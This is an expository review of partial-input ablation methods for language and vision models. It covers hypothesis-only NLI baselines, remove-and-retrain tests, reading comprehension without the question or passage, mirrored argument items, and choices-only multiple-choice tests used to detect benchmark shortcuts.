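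The LSTM used about 200 tokens of context. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back did not affect its predictions, but replacing those words with random text from elsewhere made the predictions worse. So the predictions depended on which words occurred far back, but not on their order.

This result is strong despite the mismatch. Unfamiliar input normally makes a model worse, so the mismatch can explain little when the penalty doesn't rise at all. The large losses are harder to interpret. Deleting all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than 5 tokens back raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 65%. Some of that increase could be due to the strangeness of the remaining text. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore also deleted the same number of words at random, which raised perplexity by only 17%. Random deletion produces strange text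 too, so most of the extra damage probably comes from losing those particular words. This control also holds the amount of text constant, which O'Connor and Andreas's comparison of frequent and rare words does not.

Distant word order made no difference to the LSTM, whereas a full shuffle deprived O'Connor and Andreas's models of 84% of the long-range information. These results are not directly comparable, because O'Connor and Andreas tested a different kind of network and expressed the loss as a share of the little information that distant text provided. The results would be compatible even if the same network had produced both, because a model can fail to use information that another model of the same class could learn to use.

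### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case for retraining. It examines methods that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image network's decision. Researchers usually checked such a method by replacing the highlighted pixels with a uniform colour and measuring how far the network's accuracy fell. A steep fall counted as evidence that the method had found the right pixels.

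To find out how much of the fall came from the alteration itself, Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels at random in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard network that scored 76.68% on intact pictures scored 0.5% on the altered ones. The same kind of network scored 63.53% when trained from scratch on altered pictures. The remaining 10% of the pixels held most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the first network could use almost none of it.

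They therefore proposed a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter deletes from both the training and test pictures the pixels that a highlighting method ranks highest, trains a new network, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random deletions. Three popular highlighting methods had seemed to work in tests without retraining, but under ROAR they did no better than choosing pixels at random.

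Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which each item has 16 numbers, only 4 of which contain information about the answer. They deleted the 12 uninformative numbers first. The accuracy of a finished linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the deletions reached the informative numbers. They consider this a flaw in the frozen test, because it made uninformative inputs look important.

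Yet the finished model was using those inputs. All 16 numbers contain the same strong noise, which mostly hides the weak signal about the answer in the 4 informative ones. A linear model can use the other 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it. When those 12 are removed, the model can no longer do this correctly and makes mistakes. A retrained model learns to cancel the noise using the numbers that remain. The frozen test correctly showed that the finished model depended on the 12 numbers, while ROAR correctly showed that the task didn't require them.

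ROAR's weakness, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it scores a retrained network instead of the one whose behaviour needed explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that ROAR measures a series of retrained models and so is more of a guide to the key features of the dataset. A retrained network may learn a cue that the original never used, like the hospital tokens in the blacked-out X-rays. If two parts of a picture contain the same information, deleting one doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy, even if the original relied on that part alone. Hooker and colleagues suggest deleting more and more pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would reveal when the last copy has gone but not which copy the original network had used.

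A less drastic remedy is to keep the finished model and choose a better replacement for the part removed. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) studies the removal of internal parts of a model, but its reasoning also applies to inputs. It distinguishes deletion, in which the model loses information it needed, from spoofing, in which the replacement misleads the model. A replacement can mislead the model by making it treat one input as another, or by creating a combination unlike anything in training.

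To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a part's output. In one test on a small version of GPT-2, the best constant for a typical part caused 11% as much loss as setting its output to zero. Both replacements remove all information about the input, so the other 89% of the loss from zeroing was due to spoofing. An experimenter who withholds the image from a visual question has a similar choice between a black picture, a grey one, an unrelated photograph and no picture, and each could give a different score.

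### Models that researchers prompt

Researchers seldom retrain the largest language models because retraining is too expensive and companies often give outsiders access only through prompts, so most ablations on these models are frozen tests. Unfamiliar input may be less of a problem for these models than it was for the networks of 2018, since pretraining covers an enormous range of text, including lists, fragments and garbled pages.

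*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could still find the answer when those steps were out of order. On a 2025 mathematics competition, models that received the steps with all the words shuffled got between 62% and 90% of the problems right. When random words replaced the originals, they got less than 3%. One model did about as well on shuffled words before any fine-tuning (78%), so its ability to use them seems to come from pretraining.

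Confusion can't explain the scores that remain after words are shuffled, so these models clearly do not need word order to produce an answer. They may not need the written-out reasoning either, because it often contains the final number, which a model could pick out. Shuffling tokens, which breaks up words and numbers, reduced accuracy to 1.33% for one model and 3.33% for another. Breaking up the numbers may have destroyed necessary information, or the models may never have learned to read such text. Only retraining the models on token-shuffled text and testing them again could distinguish these explanations.

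Prompted models can also fail in a way that has little to do with lost information. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that when the nouns were deleted from three inference benchmarks, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to between 96% and 99% of the items, and Qwen3.8-27B did so for 90% of the items in one benchmark. With intact text, the most frequent answer accounted for 51% to 64% of responses. A model that nearly always gives the same answer will score close to chance even if its internal scores still partly distinguish the items.

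The experimenters therefore recentred the scores that the models assigned to each answer, to correct for the general lean towards one of them. This recovered up to 10 points of accuracy, but made little difference for OLMo 3 models. A measure of how well the scores rank the items, which doesn't depend on the threshold between answers, gave similar results. The order of the benchmarks, from least to most affected by the deletion, stayed the same for three of the four models. So the raw scores in a frozen test can fairly indicate which benchmark is most affected and still exaggerate how much a particular model lost. Recentring takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's answer scores, which a company may not provide.

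Some researchers use finished models to study the data instead. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measures how text at various distances helps to predict what comes next in human writing. It uses two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, without further training. It gives them up to 1,024 tokens of context, intact or shuffled, and treats the difference in how well they predict as the benefit of word order. But both models had learned from text in its normal order, and O'Connor and Andreas's comparison suggests that part of this difference could come from the models' trouble with shuffled text. The experiment would then overstate how much word order matters in the language itself.

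Two substitutes for retraining a large model require less compute. One is to put reduced examples in the prompt. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates PVI with two prompts instead of two fine-tuned models. One prompt contains a few inputs with their labels, followed by the item in question, and the other contains only the labels. The model can adapt slightly to the missing input, though a prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set.

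Lu and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, and their estimates depended noticeably on the choice of examples. The median correlation between estimates from different sets of examples was 0.71, but the correlation was below 0.3 in 23% of cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found correlations above 0.85 when they fine-tuned BERT repeatedly on SNLI from different random starting points. Lu and colleagues' estimates were also much noisier for small models than for GPT-3, the largest model they tested.

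The other substitute is to train a small model, which describes only the benchmark. Brown and colleagues did this in their audit of visual benchmarks, fine-tuning a text-only model on most of a benchmark's questions and scoring it on the rest. They write that "the probe audits the data, not a model". The probe took about 36 minutes on a single processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, and it found patterns that a prompted blind test had missed. A large model seeing each question for the first time has not learned from the other answers, so it may not benefit from the same patterns. Researchers still have to test this by withholding the video from that model and measuring how much of its score remains.

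## Removing one of two texts

In 2018, three research groups independently removed the premises from natural language inference benchmarks and trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The label describes how the two texts relate, so these classifiers should have scored near chance, but on the largest benchmarks they got more than half of the items right. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, took the idea from work on a story-completion test, where another group had achieved the best score at the time with a classifier that read only the two candidate endings.

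### Hypothesis-only baselines

The simplest classifier was fastText, an off-the-shelf program that uses only the words and adjacent word pairs in a text. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained it on the hypotheses alone from SNLI, the benchmark built from photo captions. It labeled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor whose premises come from genres including fiction, letters and telephone calls, it scored 52% to 54%, against a chance level of 35%.

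Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets using InferSent, a neural network that normally encodes both texts. They removed the half that reads the premise and retrained the rest on each dataset. On six of the datasets, the reduced model did better than always predicting the most common label.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
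| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | A program swapped words for supposed paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | An adjective added to or removed from the premise | 85.3% | 85.3% |
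| SICK | Rules rewrote existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | A noun put in place of a pronoun | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The gains were mostly largest where people had written hypotheses for the dataset, but hypotheses produced in other ways also contained cues. In FN+, the program often made its false hypotheses by inserting a word that didn't fit, as in "That is the way the system creations". In a sample of the network's answers that Poliak and colleagues read, 88% of the hypotheses it had correctly labeled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labeled "not entailed". The network may have been using bad grammar as a sign of "not entailed".

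In SPR, much of the score that remains without the premise seems to come from general knowledge. Its hypotheses have forms such as "X was sentient", and the network labelled "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" correctly without seeing their premises. Poliak and colleagues consider using general knowledge less objectionable than exploiting bad grammar, but think that items which need the premise are a more interesting test of inference.

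A chance-level score does not always show that a dataset requires both texts. A DPR hypothesis repeats the whole premise with the pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", so a person could label it without the premise. The network probably scored at chance because the task was too hard for it, since the best published result with both texts was also about 50%.

### How writing habits gave the labels away

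Workers who have to write thousands of sentences find quick ways to do it. Gururangan and colleagues listed the words most strongly associated with each label in SNLI and inferred the workers' habits from them.

- To write something definitely true, workers made the caption vaguer. A dog became an "animal", a guitar an "instrument" and a beach "outdoors".
- To write something that might be true, they added a detail or a motive. Words such as "tall", "sad", "first" and "because" are therefore signs of a neutral item.
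- To write something false, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that the people in the photograph were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" is another sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Bowman and colleagues' sample answers for the photograph of two dogs mentioned "animals outdoors", a purpose ("to catch a stick") and pets sitting on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues think that this example primed the workers.

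Hypothesis length was also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, partly because workers wrote some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier's 67% came from many small habits in the workers' writing rather than a few obvious words.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy items, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard items, which it hadn't. The best of three models that read both texts scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI items from genres seen in training, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. They released the hard subsets as additional tests and concluded that researchers had overestimated progress on inference.

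The hard subset is a biased sample, however. FastText got every item in it wrong, so the cues there tend to point to the wrong label, and a model that gives them any weight will lose points. The gap suggests that full-input models use the cues, but it doesn't measure how much they use them. Deleting the easy items wouldn't produce clean data either, because if every contradiction containing "no" disappears, "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels.

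### Reading comprehension without the question or the passage

In a reading-comprehension item, a model answers a question about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, retrained three existing models on corrupted versions of five benchmarks. For passage-only tests, they gave each passage a random question. For question-only tests, they randomised the passage. Where the model had to pick its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words.

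On some benchmarks, models did about as well without one of the texts. In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. One model chose the right verb in 55.7% of items when it saw only the question and 52.5% when it also saw the story. The same happened with prepositions, which a reader can often guess from the sentence around the gap. The story mattered more for names. A stronger model got 74.9% of them right with the story and 50.6% without it.

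Passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of stories that a program wrote from templates with a 150-word vocabulary. In Who-did-What, where the model must identify the person whose name is missing from a news sentence, a passage-only model scored 52.2%, compared with 67.0% with both texts. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the models had memorised facts about particular people.

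On two benchmarks, scores fell sharply when either the question or the passage was removed. The CNN dataset, also made from news stories, uses codes in place of names to prevent this kind of memorisation. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 38.3% without the question and 25.6% without the passage. On SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, the F1 score (which here measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one) fell from 79.1% to 14.8% without the question and 4.0% without the passage.

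SQuAD's low question-only score is partly due to the answer format. The network could answer only by selecting a span of the passage, which was now mostly random words. It could not generate an answer it had learned in training.

Kaushik and Lipton recommended that researchers report question-only and passage-only scores with every new dataset and every new model, as Poliak and colleagues had recommended for hypothesis-only scores. They also suspected that researchers have an incentive not to report them, since reviewers may be more likely to accept a dataset paper that leaves out unflattering ablations.

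### The argument-reasoning case

Researchers can also use a partial-input test to challenge a single impressive result. Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. The model must choose the right warrant, which is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. Guessing scores 50%, and only one system in a 2018 competition scored above 60%.

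Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task. Its best score in 20 runs was 77%, three points below people with no training in the task. The result surprised them because the items require world knowledge that the task does not supply.

The strongest single cue Niven and Kao found was the word "not". In 64% of items, exactly one warrant contains it, and that warrant is correct 61% of the time. This cue alone is too weak to explain BERT's 77%. Choosing the warrant with "not" where possible and guessing elsewhere would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%, and only 52% on the test set, where the cue is less reliable. BERT would have needed other cues as well, and they found weaker ones in common words such as "is" and "do".

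Niven and Kao then retrained BERT on parts of each item. Its best run scored 71% with the warrants alone, 75% with the reason added and 73% with the claim added instead. They added the gains of four and two points to 71% and concluded that cues account for BERT's entire 77%. This sum is unreliable because it uses the luckiest run in each condition. The median run scored 71% on complete items and 67% on warrants alone, but only 57% with the reason added and 50% with the claim added.

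Their better evidence is a test set in which cues in the warrants cannot help. The task's creators had written each wrong warrant so that it leads from the same reason to the opposite claim. Niven and Kao could therefore make a mirrored copy of any item by negating the claim and switching the correct answer. One of their examples, in paraphrase, is about Google:

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
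|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly does no harm | Google's monopoly does harm |
| Reason | Nobody has to search with Google | Nobody has to search with Google |
| Correct warrant | Rival sites do not send their users to Google | Every rival site sends its users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every rival site sends its users to Google | Rival sites do not send their users to Google |

Mirroring defeats the cues for the following reasons:

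1. Both items contain the same two warrants, so a model that reads only the warrants makes the same choice in both.
2. The correct choice is different in each, so the model gets exactly one of the two right.
3. Its score over all the pairs must therefore be 50%, whichever cues it uses, including any that nobody has noticed. If it got 77% of the originals right, it would get 23% of the copies right.
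4. Adding the reason doesn't help, because the reason is also the same in both items. To get both right, the model has to take the claim into account.

BERT, trained on the original items and tested on the mirrored set, scored 50% in its median run and 53% in its best. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The result does show that its success on the original test was no evidence that it could comprehend arguments. Mirroring does not neutralise cues that combine the claim with a warrant, and BERT scored above chance when its training data also included negated claims.

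The task's creators came close to finding the problem when they added mirrored items to the training set. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that their networks then did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that the task could not be solved by looking at words and phrases, but the mirrored items had probably removed the cues that made it partly solvable that way.

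### Mirrored claims in fact-checking

In FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, a model decides whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone and it scored 61.7%, where chance is 33.3%. Annotators had created false claims by altering true ones, often by negating them, and 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training claims were in refuted claims. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored no higher without the evidence (61.5%) but reached 88.9% with it.

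Schuster and colleagues wrote a second version of both the claim and the evidence, changing the fact they state. For example, they wrote an American version of the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and of its evidence. Pairing both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four items, in which every text appears once with the label "supports" and once with "refutes". A BERT model that read both texts scored 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the new items, where guessing gives 50%.

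Unlike the mirrored arguments, many of these items contain false statements about real people. A model that has memorized that Tim Roth is English may reject the claim that he is American even when the evidence supports it, so the fall could reflect reliance on writing habits, memorized facts, or both. Schuster and colleagues thought memorized facts mattered little in FEVER. An older claim-only network scored 57.3% when it started with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones. But those representations held far less knowledge than a current language model does.

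### Results from 2025 and 2026

Partial-input models still score well on many benchmarks. In inference datasets, the main cause is still the way people or programs write the hypotheses. In question answering, the main cause is now often information the model has already learned.

Replacing the human writers with language models made the cues stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to three 2023 models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses alone. BERT labeled 86% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in 133,629 training items, mostly to contradict a caption. A simple classifier that saw only ten words scored above 60% on each model's dataset.

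Other new datasets do better. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, reports a hypothesis-only test of two 27-billion-parameter models from the Gemma 3 family. Their F1 scores were 77% to 88% with both texts and 21% to 29% with only the hypothesis. The paper infers that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts, since random guessing would score 33%. These models clearly need the premise, but their below-chance scores suggest that they leaned towards one answer without it. Always giving the same answer would score 17% if the labels are balanced and F1 is averaged over them. A classifier trained on the hypotheses could still find cues that these models missed.

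In fact-checking, the effect of removing the evidence varies by benchmark. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained Longformer, a 2020 model, on the social media claims in ClimateCheck, without the evidence. It reached 61.8% accuracy, beating Llama 3.1 models and the top two systems from a 2025 competition, all of which had retrieved evidence. Longformer had an advantage over the Llama models, which had not been trained on this dataset. The retrieved evidence was also poor, with the best search method putting only 12% of the relevant documents in its top five. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the best system with evidence scored 70.2%, while the claim-only networks stayed below 47%.

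The evidence can contain artifacts too. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines those that come from how designers construct "not enough information" items.

A model's prior knowledge matters most in retrieval-augmented question answering, where a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) withheld the documents from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models in 2025. The models still answered 31% to 82% of the questions in three popular benchmarks. The researchers then rebuilt the questions around unfamiliar names and discarded any that a model could answer unaided. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-5's score without documents fell from 50% to 1.4%.

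GPT-5's score with the correct documents also fell on the rebuilt questions, from 84% to 43%. Either prior knowledge had helped GPT-5 even when it had the documents, or the rebuilt questions were harder or contained errors. So a low score without the documents isn't enough to show that a rebuilt benchmark is a good test of reading them.

SQuAD scores depend less on the passage than they did in 2018. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 24% to 32% of the questions without it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that they do so by recalling facts. Small models trained on ordinary text answered 11% to 40% of SQuAD questions without the passage, while models trained on text with the names removed answered fewer than 2%.

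Models can also answer some questions in web-search benchmarks without searching. BrowseComp's questions are meant to require long searches, yet *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly without tools in at least one of four attempts. On 335 new questions about obscure events from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2%. Repeated attempts inflate such figures. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) reports that, on older question sets, many attempts without retrieval often match or beat a single attempt with retrieval.

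With these models, the result also depends on how the experimenter removes the text. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model without documents got none of the HotpotQA questions right under its normal instructions and 67% right when told to give its best guess. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model instructed to answer only from the retrieved passages. When given irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 trials. With no passages and a different instruction, it got 83.7% right, about six points more than with the passages the search normally found. An experimenter who tried only irrelevant passages would have concluded that the questions could not be answered without the right documents.

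## Removing the question from multiple-choice tests

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports choices-only tests on ARC, a benchmark of grade-school science questions. These tests show a model the answer options but not the question. One item's options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen.

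The model correctly chose the car engine. The missing question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which is one that gives off heat, and an engine burns fuel. But the model found the answer without any chemistry, by picking the option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which also burns fuel but does belong in a kitchen. This time the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out, on the grounds that the other three all heat or preserve things, but the correct answer was the gas stove.

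### Ways to answer without the question

Besides picking the odd one out, models can use several other strategies:

- Compare length and precision. Writers often add words to make the right option strictly true and take less trouble over the wrong ones. With numbers, one model chose 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" value.
- Recall facts. A model may prefer an option that is true whatever the question was, such as a statement that living things need energy to survive.
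- Eliminate. A food chain in which spiders eat grass or rabbits eat mice is probably not the right answer to anything.
- Reconstruct the question. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees.

Recalling facts, eliminating false statements and reconstructing the question all require knowledge that a science test is meant to measure, so researchers disagree about whether a high choices-only score means a benchmark is flawed.

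### The first tests on language models

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models, the largest being Llama 2 70B, prompts with the answer choices but no question. They used ARC, MMLU (57 subjects, many at college level) and HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain over that baseline was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

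The researchers tested whether the models had memorised the benchmarks by showing them each question with four copies of the right answer or four blanks. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and none did. A model that remembered the answer's wording but not its letter would also have failed, so the test rules out only one form of memorisation.

They then tested whether the models judged each option separately or compared them. They showed the models one option at a time, asked if it was correct, and converted the replies into a comparable score. For example, a model that accepted two options, one of them correct, got half a point. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than with all four options together, so comparison seems to account for part of their success. On HellaSwag, two of the models scored higher when they saw one option at a time.

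Finally, the models wrote a question to fit the options and answered it. This gave about the same accuracy as a plain choices-only prompt on ARC and MMLU. The researchers read 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option. Its question matched the real one in 42% of them. When it picked a wrong option, its question never matched.

### Reasoning models

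In 2025 experiments, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 1,000 items sampled from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning.

Without the question, every model beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gets about 25%. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw just the choices, compared with 25 when they also saw the question (the paper's introduction gives 27). Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer barely improved its choices-only accuracy.

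On SuperGPQA, a few models that answered without reasoning scored about the same with and without the question, so their ordinary scores could have come entirely from the answer options. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores, evidently because the extra computation helps models more when they have the question.

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Balepur and colleagues told the models to use "any strategy necessary". With a standard prompt from an evaluation library, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's choices-only score on ARC fell from 48.4% to 41.3% when the model reasoned. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers attributed such drops mainly to models declining to answer. A choices-only score therefore depends partly on how often a model guesses rather than declines.

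### Reading the reasoning traces

To find out how the models guessed, one researcher sorted 180 written traces from ARC by strategy. A second checked 20 of them, with 93% agreement. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model. Some relied on shallow cues, as in the kitchen item, but more recalled facts, eliminated options, described patterns or guessed the missing question. On ARC, shallow cues were more common in traces that led to wrong answers. On MMLU, no strategy reliably predicted success or failure.

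When a trace included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of the correct answers on ARC and 9% of the wrong ones. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. So when these models stated a guess and got the item right, they had usually inferred the real question, though memory may have helped, since both benchmarks had been public for years. Balepur and colleagues can't rule this out, although none of the guesses repeated a question word for word.

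All this assumes that the traces describe how the models chose. The researchers ran three checks:

1. Models kept the answer they had given without reasoning far more often than chance would predict.
2. GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked, with over 90% accuracy.
3. The researchers altered the options of 42 items, for instance by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

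These checks are fairly weak. A model that picked the longest option and then invented a justification would pass the first two. The third used conspicuous alterations, and a model whose traces mention an out-of-place banana may still leave out a slight difference in length. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces only as "soft evidence". The gas stove example is more convincing because they changed the item and the answer changed, but they report only one such repair.

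The researchers also read traces from the same items with the question restored. The models still mentioned shallow cues, but usually after solving the problem, to check their answers. This suggests that they did not depend on those cues when the question was present, though this inference also assumes that the traces accurately reflect how the models reached their answers.

### Training on the options alone

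In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat models' success at answering from the options alone as a reason to give up multiple choice. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer without seeing the question. They trained it on part of each benchmark, or on a separate training set where one existed, and scored it on unseen items.

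| Benchmark | Random guessing | Trained on options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% |

As in Brown and colleagues' audit of visual benchmarks, training revealed cues that prompting had not. On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored only 23% when the researchers prompted it without training. GoldenSwag's designers had reported that choices-only prompts were less successful on their benchmark than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better on GoldenSwag.

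Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not use such cues when it can see the question. They mainly object that choosing among options is a different task from producing an answer. Users seldom give a language model four candidate answers, one of which is guaranteed to be right. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a model uses knowledge to reconstruct the question, because it still relies on options that a user would not provide. Balepur and colleagues' more lenient view makes sense if the score is only meant to show that a model knows some science.

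Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The model receives only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether this means the same as the reference answer. They tested the method on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check answers exactly, and measured agreement with the program's results using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Answer matching reached 0.97 even with a very small matching model, while multiple-choice grading of the same problems reached 0.26. In most of the multiple-choice errors, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer without the options.

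The researchers graded by hand about 800 written answers each for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models used as graders agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Scores on the GPQA-Diamond items were more than 20 points lower than with multiple choice, and the rankings of several models changed. The method costs no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider.

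Options also help a model in legitimate ways, such as revealing that a calculation has gone wrong, so the drop in scores isn't a measure of shortcuts. Answer matching suits only some questions, because many make no sense without their options or have several good answers. Removing those questions cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept vague or multiple answers.

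### Pooling the options

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) keep the options but make elimination harder in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They take several questions on the same passage or topic and merge all the options into one list. With five questions of four options each, the model must assign each question one of 20 options and use none twice. A model that recognises the right answers should score just as well as before, but one that had been ruling out three weak alternatives now also has to reject the right answers to the other questions.

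On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 3 points (from 95.5% to 92.3%) and the scores of the most affected models by 24. The length of the option list does not seem to be the cause. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated passages, every text model did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice.

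Pooling the options from several questions leaves the questions in place, so it tests how already trained models behave on complete items, which a choices-only classifier cannot do. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only about one point under pooling, although Chandak and colleagues' classifier had found plenty of cues in the options. Strong models apparently have little need to eliminate options. Pooling may miss other cues, though. On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of a model's picks came from the question's own four options, so models can largely tell which options belong together and could still favour the longest of them.

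### BenchMarker

Some choices-only successes may be harmless, and *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for separating these from shortcuts. The tool counts an item as containing a shortcut if a model can answer it from the options alone and the question it reconstructs from them does not match the real one. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) attempt each item, and the majority decides. GPT-5 judges whether the questions match.

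The researchers compared this judge with human labels on 271 items. It agreed with them 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed 64% of the time. The annotators only decided whether two questions tested the same thing, so the comparison supports the matching step but not the assumption that a mismatch means the model used a shallow cue. A model might infer the wrong question and still choose the right answer by recalling facts or by luck.

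The rule can also miss shortcuts, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, may be an example. In an audit of up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, the models answered 83% of the TruthfulQA items without the question, but the rule classed only 6% as shortcuts. Many TruthfulQA options are full sentences that repeat the question's wording, which makes the question easy to reconstruct. A model could reconstruct the question but still choose its answer by looking for the odd one out, and the rule would class the item as harmless.

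Elsewhere in the audit, the tool found shortcuts in 31% of HellaSwag items and 12% of MMLU items. These shortcuts do not seem to have inflated ordinary scores. When ten models saw the whole question, their accuracy was 77% both on items with shortcuts and on the rest, and removing the affected items did not change the models' ranking. When the researchers instead removed every item that models could answer from the options alone, accuracy on the remaining items was lower. The easy items therefore seem to be mainly those whose question a model can reconstruct, perhaps because they are common exam questions.

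*BenchMarker* also checks items against 19 rules for writing exam questions, and violations of these rules had a larger effect. Models scored 75% on items that broke at least two rules and 83% on the others. Leaving out the faulty items moved some models by two places in the ranking.

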